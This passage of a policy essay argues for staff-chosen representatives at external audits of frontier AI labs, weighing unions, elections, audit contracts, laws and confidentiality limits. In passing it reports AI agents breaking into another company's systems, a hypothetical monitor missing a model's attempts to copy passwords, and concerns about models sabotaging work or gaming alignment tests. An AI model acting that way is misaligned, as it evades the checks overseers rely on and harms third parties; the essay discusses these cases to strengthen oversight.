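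A lab that refuses open conversations may still accept a representative, because it would then have to train one known person in the confidentiality rules instead of several thousand. For the auditor, this would be second best, but much better than a contact list that management alone controls. It would also be easy to try. OpenAI could let its staff elect one person for each assessment, add that person to the approved-contact list, and invite them to the briefings. Apollo has four months, which is long enough to see whether the representative tells it anything new, but a contested election could take up half of Transluce's six weeks.

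## Who could represent lab staff, and what would give them the right

Lab staff are in less personal danger than factory workers, and their auditors have much less legal power than OSHA inspectors. These differences affect who should represent the staff and how firmly anyone can promise that person a place on the audit. They also complicate the case for an election, which seems the obvious way to pick a representative because factory workers may choose theirs.

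### Whose safety the audit protects

A roofer who accompanies an OSHA inspector could be injured by the hazards the inspector is checking for. The main dangers examined in an AI audit, such as a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, threaten people outside the lab as much as its staff. Staff, however, earn a salary from the company and often own shares in it.

Lab staff can claim to know things that the auditor doesn't, but they can't claim to speak for the people at risk, as a roofer can. So while factory workers elect someone to defend their interests, lab staff would vote mainly to keep management from choosing their representative. That representative should act as a well-informed witness and leave regulators and elected politicians to decide how much risk the public should bear.

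Some lab staff organise on behalf of outsiders. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) attributes much of the push for a union at Google DeepMind's London office to concern about how the Israeli military uses the company's technology in Gaza. But people in Gaza have no vote on who represents DeepMind's staff, so a representative may be sincerely concerned about the public without having any mandate from it.

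### What an auditor can't compel

Unlike an OSHA inspector, an auditor at an AI lab can't get a warrant. The company decides when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them, and the Frontier Model Forum treats this as normal practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select.

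A lab can limit an outside investigation even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. A staff representative could have suggested another question, but OpenAI could have refused it.

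An auditor who wants a staff representative present can ask the lab for one. If the lab says no, the auditor can decline the job, or take it and tell readers that the lab refused.

### How air-crash investigators use interested parties

US air-crash investigations are in one way a closer comparison than OSHA inspections, because most of the people at risk are passengers and outsiders take part for their expertise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, can't employ a specialist in every aircraft, so under its "party system" it invites organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved to supply technical experts. These organisations usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union.

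The experts join small groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, that examine subjects like the engines or the crew's training. A pilot might explain, for example, why crews tend to ignore a particular alarm. The parties can submit their own view of the cause, but the NTSB analyses the evidence and decides on the cause without them. It doesn't let lawyers or insurers serve as party representatives.

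RAND, a US research institute, examined the system's conflict of interest in *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study that the NTSB commissioned. It found that the companies best placed to help were often the ones that victims' families would sue. Their experts might therefore have reasons to take part beyond preventing the next crash, and RAND considered the system potentially unreliable in complex accidents. It wanted the NTSB to depend less on the parties by training its own staff better and using independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories, but it didn't recommend abolishing the system.

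The NTSB opened a training academy in 2003 and rewrote its investigation rules in 2017, but it kept the party system, and the conflict of interest remains. The agency can expel a party that breaks the rules. In 2014 it removed the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from the investigation of a crash in Alabama after each commented publicly on the case.

An AI auditor could separate establishing facts from drawing conclusions, as the NTSB does, but it would be harder to copy the rivalry between the parties to a crash investigation. A manufacturer has a reason to blame the crew, and the pilots' union has a reason to blame the aircraft, so each may produce evidence that the other would prefer to leave out. A lone staff representative has no such rival, so an auditor might learn more from two, one from the team that trained the model and one from the team that monitors it. Unlike an AI auditor,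 the NTSB can also subpoena records if the parties are unhelpful.

### A union

No frontier AI lab appears to recognise a union for its research staff. Google DeepMind may become the first to do so. The campaign there began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to Fortune (2026). Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

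Google refused to voluntarily recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, but offered to meet both unions through Acas, a public mediation body. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) emphasised the refusal, while the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the talks a "historic first".

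The meetings left staff feeling that Google was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in the UK, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of staff who would be covered at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. Staff expect to vote in the coming months.

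Two other announcements concern access, which lets a union recruit staff but, unlike recognition, gives it no right to bargain for them. Meta agreed in September to give the union Prospect access to its UK employees, according to *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline* (Collins, 2026). Google followed in November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

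In the United States, unions are weaker still. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% elsewhere, and links the low rate to high pay and stock options. A DeepMind employee told her that some people at Anthropic now support organising, partly because they worry about the concentration of power in the company's governance. This account is second-hand and doesn't indicate how many people are involved.

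Even if the union wins in London, that might not help with audits. DeepMind's legal position is that staff can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. The organisers want more, including a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. If the company is right, the union would need a separate agreement before it could send anyone to an auditor's meetings. It would also represent only UK staff, while an audit might concern a model that staff in California trained.

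The union's mandate could be fairly weak too. Organisers hope that more than half of the office's 1,200 staff will vote. If 600 did, 301 votes would be enough to win, which is about a quarter of the staff. The union would still have a better mandate than an escort, and it could train its representatives and defend them in a way that a group of colleagues could not. Where staff have a union, it should be able to nominate the representative, but requiring one would exclude almost every frontier lab today.

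### An elected delegate

Staff can elect a representative without a union. The harder problem is that anyone they elect will have conflicts of interest, including financial ones.

Suppose a delegate owns $2 million of company shares and knows about a gap in the monitoring of AI agents. If news of the gap would lower the share price by 5%, speaking up would cost the delegate $100,000. Keeping quiet could cost more. If there is a 20% chance that the gap leads to an accident that halves the share price, the expected loss is:

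0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million = $200,000

A delegate who plans to keep the shares for years should therefore speak up, if only out of self-interest, but one who can sell next month will probably do so before any accident and has a reason to stay silent until the sale. This conflict of interest is worst around a stock market listing, which is also when investors most want a reliable audit.

A ban on shareholders would exclude most of the people worth choosing. Medicine has a more practical rule, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites as an example of good practice. On the panels that write guidelines for American heart doctors, members with ties to a company can discuss recommendations that affect it but can't vote on them. A staff representative would have no vote on an audit's findings anyway, so it would probably be enough to tell the auditor roughly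 how many shares the representative owns and when they can be sold.

Loyalty to a team is harder to handle, because the person who knows most about a problem often works beside the people who caused it. An engineer may not want to tell an auditor that a friend switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. If the delegate stays out of sessions about their own team, the auditor loses an expert. To avoid this, the auditor can have a delegate from another team attend the briefing, then interview the expert separately as a witness.

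Staff also disagree about risk. If 70% of a lab's employees think its safeguards are good enough and 30% don't, the 70% will probably get their way in a vote for one delegate. The auditor will then hear from someone who mostly agrees with management, even though the staff chose that person freely.

Three delegates elected by proportional voting would be better. Under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, a candidate for one of three places needs this many of the 1,000 votes:

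1,000/(3 + 1) + 1 = 251

The 300 worried employees can therefore be sure of electing one delegate if they rank their own candidates first. With two places, the threshold would be 334, and they might elect no one. The three delegates needn't all attend every meeting, and the auditor doesn't need them to agree.

Readers of the audit should also learn about such disagreements. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of employees. An auditor could go a little further and report that the staff's delegates had disagreed.

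### A safety researcher chosen by colleagues

The lab's safety researchers could choose one of their own instead. This person would understand the auditor's questions, know which tests the company had skipped, and need little training. That is a big advantage over a delegate from the sales team when an audit lasts only six weeks.

However, much of the audit will examine the safety researchers' own work. The person who designed the tests for deception is a poor choice to accompany an auditor who is assessing those tests. Safety researchers may also be too harsh, as well as too kind. For example, a team that has spent a year asking for more computing power would benefit if the auditor found that it needed more.

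The people most likely to contradict a safety team may work outside it. Engineers who run the company's computers see which agents have access to what, and may know that a written rule has never worked. If only the safety team votes, these engineers have no say. The best compromise is probably to let all staff vote but reserve one of the three places for someone who works on safety.

### An outside expert named by staff

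Staff could also name someone from outside the company, as workers can under OSHA's 2024 rule. An outsider would have no job at the lab to lose and no shares received as pay. But they would know no more about the lab's internal systems than the auditor, so they could add little to a briefing about those systems.

Outsiders have conflicts of interest too, because AI safety is a small field in which people often change jobs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes evaluators' close ties to AI companies and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk. Its examples include the head of Guidelight, a body that works on AI standards, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their links to the movement. An expert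 who shares friends and funders with the auditor is less likely to challenge the auditor's assumptions, though such links don't show that anyone's judgment is wrong.

Staff would therefore need rules about whom they could name as their representative. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under a similar rule at an AI lab, an expert who left a rival company two years ago would have to disclose that job. Disclosure seems better than a four-year ban, which would exclude many of the people who understand current models.

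An outsider would be most useful as an adviser to an elected employee. The employee would attend the briefings, and the adviser would explain beforehand what auditors usually miss and what to listen for. The lab would then not have to share any secrets with the adviser.

### A clause in the audit contract

The quickest way to give staff representatives this right is to write it into the contract between the lab and the auditor. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its details, so they could include such a clause without reopening an existing agreement.

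The clause would have to give the staff's delegates information in advance as well as a right to attend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. If the delegates received those claims a week before the briefing, they could ask their colleagues about them and arrive able to point to specific evidence, such as a log file.

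A contract between the lab and the auditor would protect staff less than it protects the auditor, because staff don't sign it. If management stops inviting the delegates, only the auditor can clearly complain, and it may prefer to save its complaints for something bigger. California law lets outsiders enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit, so the lab and the auditor could write the clause to let staff enforce it. But a cautious lab would probably state in the contract that only the two signatories can enforce it.

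Contracts also differ between auditors, so an auditor who insists on staff delegates could lose work to one who doesn't. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

### An auditors' standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, already has a standard, AEF-1, that could include such terms. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and comes with a checklist. METR used it for its report on the risks from internal AI agents, and Transluce will use it to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

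Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. One question on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. METR could truthfully answer no for its assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. His source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn of them, but not from the checklist answer.

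AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and if Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Even if nothing is wrong in this case, Bak-Coleman seems right that the wording leaves a gap.

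The forum's newer letter is more relevant to staff. Its signatories want evaluators to have "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff" and the kind of access that the company's own highly privileged employees have. They don't ask for staff to be present when management briefs the evaluator. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but don't mention the same protection for employees who talk to them.

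The forum could add two questions to the checklist without any lab's agreement: "Could someone chosen by the staff attend management's briefings? If not, who refused?" Labs could still refuse, but readers could compare their answers, and a company that refused every time would have to explain why.

A standard becomes more powerful when auditors need approval to work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. No such body exists yet for AI, but if its standards required auditors to invite staff delegates, no accredited auditor could gain an advantage over competitors by leaving delegates out.

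### A condition in law

Only a law could give staff a right the lab can't refuse. Interest in compulsory audits is growing. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and proposals from industry.

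Existing rules give outsiders little access to staff, and none of the AI rules provides for staff to be present:

| Rule or proposal | Can an outsider question staff? | Can a staff representative be present? |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety law, for comparison | Yes, in private | Yes, during the physical inspection |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter (voluntary) | Yes, one to one | Not mentioned |
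| California's SB 53 | No audit is required | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No express power to interview staff | No |

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large labs to publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is so narrow that the attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported. The law's separate whistleblower protections don't give anyone the right to attend an audit.

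The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company provides that access through people with legal authority to represent it, which in practice means management or someone management appoints. EU competition inspectors, by contrast, can ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents during an inspection.

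The Commission has paid more attention to the experts' qualifications and independence. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on both.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier labs have signed, doesn't fill this gap. It requires a company to make its board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that its risk management is adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest meeting this requirement with an internal audit team that reports to the board and can interview staff. Such a team could hear things that an outsider wouldn't, and a lab would accept it more easily than an elected delegate. But the team would work for the company, and the public would usually see none of its findings.

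Goyal and colleagues note that federal bills in the United States would require audits of frontier labs. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from July 2026, is part of the same debate in Congress. A duty to undergo an audit would not by itself give the auditor a right to question employees, and it would certainly not give employees a right to hear what management tells the auditor. A bill would have to grant either right explicitly. Lawmakers could easily overlook this, because the debate over auditors' powers is mostly about models and data. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from model access, data and computing power, and none of their experiments involved talking to anyone at the company.

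Congress could require the lab to invite the staff's delegates to management's briefings, without giving private auditors a power of entry. The law could make an audit valid only if the lab invited the delegates or the auditor accepted its reasons for refusing. A lab that refused without a good reason would then have no valid audit, which would matter a great deal if it needed one to win government contracts. Brundage and colleagues already want governments to use audits in this way.

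The argument against legislating now is that nobody has tried these arrangements. A law that fixed the number of delegates or the method of election could leave labs with a bad system for years. Section 8(e) has lasted since 1970 partly because Congress left such details to regulations. Contracts are a better start, because an auditor and a lab can change the terms after one assessment. If labs refuse even a trial, further voluntary proposals are unlikely to help, and the case for a law becomes stronger.

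## Confidentiality limits on what is seen, said and published

A lab that agreed to try out staff representatives would have to decide what they could hear and repeat. Its rules would need to cover three flows of information: from employees to the auditor, from management or the auditor to the representative, and from any of these people to the public. A leak would do different harm in each case, so a single non-disclosure agreement would suit them poorly.

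### What could leak, and to whom

When staff talk to an auditor, the lab mainly risks its trade secrets and security. A researcher who explains why a training run failed may also reveal how the lab trains its models, and an engineer who describes a gap in monitoring has told the auditor how to get past the monitoring. The lab doesn't have to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because the auditor can test the model on the lab's own computers.

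Some answers to auditors' questions contain dangerous technical knowledge, such as the prompts that got a model to help design a pathogen. Others contain personal data. If an auditor asks why nobody read the alerts in July, the answer may be that the person responsible was on sick leave. The auditor needs to know that nobody covered the job, but not what the illness was.

Auditors who hold labs' secrets are also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a lot of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security. Such incidents give a lab good reason to keep its most valuable material on its own machines.

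The representative poses less risk when talking about their own project, because the auditor could have learned the same things in an interview. But briefings cover other people's projects. The representative may hear that the lab's next flagship model has failed a safety test, which could affect the share price if the company is about to go public. A representative who owned shares would have to stop trading until the news was out. The auditor can also be indiscreet, for example by repeating a colleague's private remarks in front of the representative.

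If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, telling three representatives adds about 0.3 percentage points to that year's chance of a leak, whether five people already knew or 200 did. But a lab usually restricts a secret to five people because a leak would be very damaging, so the same increase matters much more for such a secret.

Publication is the hardest to reverse, because once a figure is in a public report, every rival can read it. A report can also expose the people who helped with it. If a monitoring team has only four members, attributing a statement to "a member of the monitoring team" does little to hide who made it.

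### Trade-secret areas in workplace inspections

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, inspectors may see an employer's trade secrets, but Section 15 limits how officials can use or disclose them. An official who unlawfully reveals one can face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Officials may share a secret with colleagues who enforce the Act and use it in proceedings against the employer, where the court must protect it. The employer must post any citation near the place where the violation occurred, so workers find out about the hazard even if the machine involved is secret.

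These penalties apply to officials, not to an employees' representative. For representatives, 29 CFR 1903.9 limits who may enter certain areas. At the start of the inspection, the employer may identify areas that contain or might reveal a trade secret. Unless the inspector has a clear reason to question this, the inspector labels photographs and samples from those areas as confidential. If the employer asks, the representative in such an area must be an employee who works there or is authorised by the employer to enter. If there is no such representative, the inspector consults a reasonable number of the people who work there.

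This is mostly sensible. Someone who mixes a secret solvent every day learns nothing new by watching an inspector sample the air around it. The employer can't reject a representative who works in the area, but it can keep out everyone else, including the union safety specialist workers might bring under the 2024 rule.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, has a similar rule, 10 CFR 19.14. If the workers have authorised a representative, the company must tell the inspectors and let that person accompany them on inspections of physical working conditions. The representative must routinely do licensed work under the company's control and have had the same radiation safety instruction as other workers. An outsider, such as a consultant, can come only if the company and the workers' representative agree.

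The nuclear rule also bars anyone from seeing classified information without authorisation, and in any area with proprietary information the workers' representative must be someone the company had "previously authorized" to enter. Even an employee who works in the area needs this authorisation, so the employer has more control than under OSHA's rule. But requiring it in advance helps the workers, because it makes it harder for a company to wait until they have chosen a representative before deciding who may enter. An AI lab could give its staff the same protection by fixing its access lists on the day it announces an audit.

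### How secrecy narrows the choice of representative

A factory employer might mark one room as secret, but an AI lab could plausibly mark its training code, its monitoring system, its test results and every meeting about them. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), an unnamed source familiar with past dealings with the labs said that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Under a rule like OSHA's, staff would then have the least choice of representative in the areas where the auditor needed the most help.

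Even an honest lab would have this problem. Suppose its 1,000 staff elect three delegates, and 40 people have access to a restricted project. If access has no bearing on who wins, the chance that none of the three can already enter is:

960/1,000 × 959/999 × 958/998 ≈ 0.88

So there is only about a 12% chance that the staff have elected anyone who can attend the project's briefings. Otherwise, the lab must either give a delegate access or let the project's own staff choose someone. If ten of the 40 are managers, they have 30 people to choose from, all of whom may report to the person giving the briefing.

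A dishonest lab could remove a troublesome engineer's access a week before the auditor arrives. Labs change permissions all the time, so the reason would be hard to prove. Freezing the access list in advance would help, and so would telling the auditor how many people were eligible to accompany the audit. If only two were, the auditor shouldn't take the representative's silence as much of an endorsement.

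The labs may already be considering having employees in the room. One of Reuters' sources said that measures under discussion to prevent leaks included having lab employees observe embedded teams as they work. Unless staff chose them, these observers would be company escorts, with the problems that minders caused in Iraq. But a lab that trusts an employee to sit with the auditors on a secret project can't easily argue that secrecy rules out having any employee there, so the remaining dispute would be over who chooses the employee.

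Another measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI if the rule applied to individuals, but it would have to choose one lab if the rule applied to whole organisations, and few other groups could replace it at the other lab.

### Who controls the published report

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that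 protect confidential information.

The companies could keep their promises and leave an auditor's conclusions alone while still removing much of the evidence for them. This is roughly what happened with METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

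Because METR had the right to disclose the effect of the redactions, it could publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which shows readers at least roughly where the gaps are. Some redactions were hard to describe, however, because a clear description would have revealed the secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to a serious gap in the discussion of bottlenecks. METR had observed none that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it. Brinsa reports that METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

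Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers' work. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has good reason to support the redactions, since publishing the information could make it advance faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider can't tell which were made for safety.

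Cotra gives a good reason to want the evidence as well as the verdict. There is still no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, for instance, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. In a field with settled methods, readers can roughly infer what an auditor did from the opinion, but here they need to see how the auditor reached it.

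Redactions were lighter in METR's earlier report on AI agents inside four companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The difference in subject probably explains much of this, because a company's methods for speeding up its research are closer to its main commercial secrets than its safeguards against rogue agents are.

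Counting redactions can also mislead, because a company can leave material out of its report from the start. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but METR did not review whether excluding them was appropriate. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. For that review, it read the unredacted version and described the redactions made for the public. This second approach is more useful, and auditors should ask for it by default.

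An even stronger form of control is a right to approve the whole text. When METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The findings were mild, which made the informal understanding easy to keep, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would keep to it after a finding that could delay a product.

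### Attestation

In an attestation, the company formally confirms something an auditor learned informally from staff. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. "Employee discussions and attestation" is also a heading in OpenAI's common protocols for the pilot, so the other assessors may be under a similar rule.

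It makes sense to check what employees say, because an engineer may be joking, may have misunderstood a colleague, or may not know that the problem has already been fixed. A careful journalist would also look for a second source, but would not need the company's permission to print the story if the only other source refused to talk.

If OpenAI refuses to attest to what an employee said, Apollo's way around the refusal is to prove it independently, which requires access to the relevant records. If an engineer mentions a failure in a late stage of training and Apollo can see only the records of an early stage, it can't prove what the engineer said. OpenAI can therefore decline the attestation and withhold the records, leaving Apollo with only a notice that something went unconfirmed. Apollo's summary of the terms doesn't specify how much of the employee's statement such a notice could reveal.

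A request for attestation can also expose the employee. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a particular monitor was off on 9 August, the company will wonder who mentioned it. Apollo could hide the question among others, for example by asking OpenAI to confirm that each of 20 monitors was on throughout August. OpenAI would then learn much less about the source, and the answers about the other 19 monitors might also be useful.

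What a staff representative says at a briefing would presumably count as an employee discussion, so Apollo couldn't publish it without an attestation. Apollo could publish what it found itself by following the representative's advice. For example, if a representative said that the monitor was off, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm this, but if the representative suggested checking the monitoring log for 9 August, Apollo could find independent proof. Representatives under such terms should therefore bring the names of relevant files to the briefing.

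OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact parts of its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is welcome but hard to enforce, because almost any unfavourable finding at an AI lab contains something confidential.

### Results about models that the public can't use

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's internal tests, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one.

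The bar on reporting about internal-only models could hide the most important results, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. If Transluce found that such a model had deceived its users, the public would not learn this from its report. OpenAI probably doesn't want to reveal what it is about to sell. That concern is legitimate, but the harm from revealing a product fades as the product ages.

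A time limit would be fairer than a permanent bar on publishing results about an internal-only model. The auditor could publish on the model's release or after 12 months, whichever came first. OpenAI already wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin reported in September. A permanent bar is much harder to justify than a short delay while engineers close a security hole, to which few people would object.

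### A failure that the briefing leaves out

Suppose the staff on a restricted project testing an unreleased model have chosen one of the project's engineers as their representative. At a briefing, a manager tells the auditor that the monitoring system catches the model when it tries to copy passwords. The engineer knows that the system missed six of 50 attempts in an August test, but the manager doesn't mention the test.

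If the auditor has access to the project's results, the engineer should mention the monitor's fault in the meeting. If the manager replies that the team has since repaired it, the engineer can give the auditor the names of the records from the August test and from any test after the repair. Neither step discloses confidential information to anyone who isn't allowed to have it.

The case is harder if the August test used a model outside the scope of the audit. The engineer can't describe what happened, but could say, "That claim is incomplete. Please ask for every test of this monitor since July." A strict lawyer might call even this a breach, because it reveals that a relevant test exists. The terms should therefore expressly allow representatives to say that a claim is incomplete and to name the kind of record that would complete it. The lab could still refuse the request, and the auditor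 could report the refusal.

The engineer has fewer options outside the meeting. They can't tell colleagues who lack access to the project, friends at other labs or journalists. They can use the company's internal channels or go to a government agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's policy confirms that its own staff have the right to go to such agencies. Federal law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But an incomplete briefing may not break any law, and this immunity would not normally cover what the engineer tells a private auditor.

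How much the public learned would depend on the contract. The labs wrote the following terms for other audits, but applying them to this example shows how much they differ:

| Terms | What readers would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's for METR's November assessment | METR's overall conclusion about the monitor. Anthropic could remove the figures, and METR could say that it had |
| OpenAI's for Apollo | The failure, subject to redactions, if Apollo found the records or OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise, that OpenAI had declined to attest |
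| OpenAI's for Transluce | Nothing about the failure, because the model is internal-only |
| OpenAI's for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Whatever OpenAI approved, because the finding depends on non-public information |

A short published account could be enough: "The company told us that its monitor caught these attempts. The company's own records show that the monitor missed some in at least one test." This omits the model's name, how it got past the monitor and how often it succeeded, so it would be of little use to a rival or a criminal. Management could still identify the engineer, though, because everyone in the meeting heard who raised the subject.

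The lab might ask the auditor to delete the second sentence as confidential. The first sentence alone would mislead readers, and the audit would have made the manager's incomplete claim more believable. If a lab removes evidence against one of its claims, the contract should let the auditor remove the claim too, or report being unable to confirm it.

### Ways to share more

The safest way to include staff in an audit of a restricted project is to let the people who work on it choose a representative from among themselves. This is close to OSHA's rule for trade-secret areas. No one new learns the project's secrets, and the representative understands the briefing. It works less well for a small team whose members all admire their manager. A representative who sees only one project also can't notice when the auditor hears contradictory accounts from two projects. A company-wide delegate could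 attend the general briefings to catch such contradictions.

Tiered clearance would let delegates from other teams see more. A lab could sort its information into general descriptions of its safeguards, the results of particular tests, and material such as weights, passwords and exact training methods. Delegates could see the first two tiers and would almost never need the third. An auditor often wants to know whether a failure happened, and a delegate can help establish that without learning how to reproduce it. But the lab does the sorting, and may be tempted to put an embarrassing test result in the most restricted tier. An OSHA inspector with a clear reason can question an employer's claim that something is a trade secret, and an auditor should have the same right to challenge how a lab sorts its information.

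A sealed report gives the full findings to someone who can act on them, while the public gets a shorter version. Transluce will send all its findings, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the August test example, the committee would learn what the public did not and could ask management why the briefing had left it out. But the committee is part of the organisation under audit, so it will offer limited reassurance to people who distrust OpenAI.

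A public body would be more independent, and one is now trying to get this kind of access. On 27 November, the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment and requested the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

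Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that the committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that a reason not to publish something is not automatically a reason to keep it from everyone. But a committee of politicians may not be the best place to send the full report, because they would need secure storage and specialists to explain the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has specialists and, according to White's letter, already works with Anthropic on the security of Anthropic's models. The institute could read the full report and tell the committee whether the redactions hide anything that changes the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full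 report, which would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

Auditors can also publish what staff say without naming them. METR did this in its November assessment when it reported a researcher's remark that trying out an idea used to take a day or two. Hundreds of people at Anthropic could have said that, so the remark would be hard to trace. If only five people know about the August test, leaving out the name protects the source from the public but hardly at all from their manager. Unnamed statements work well for opinions and general working habits, and they let an auditor report that staff disagreed. For a specific failure, the auditor should cite a record instead of a person wherever possible.

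Representatives could help with the redactions. An auditor may not know whether a figure would help a rival, but an engineer who follows the field may be able to point to a published paper that already contains it. Representatives must not rely on what they learned in confidence at a previous employer. The lab would probably insist on making the final decision, but the auditor could still report, for example, that the lab made 40 redactions and that the staff's representative considered 12 of them unnecessary. Readers would learn more from this than from the total alone.

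## Protecting staff from retaliation

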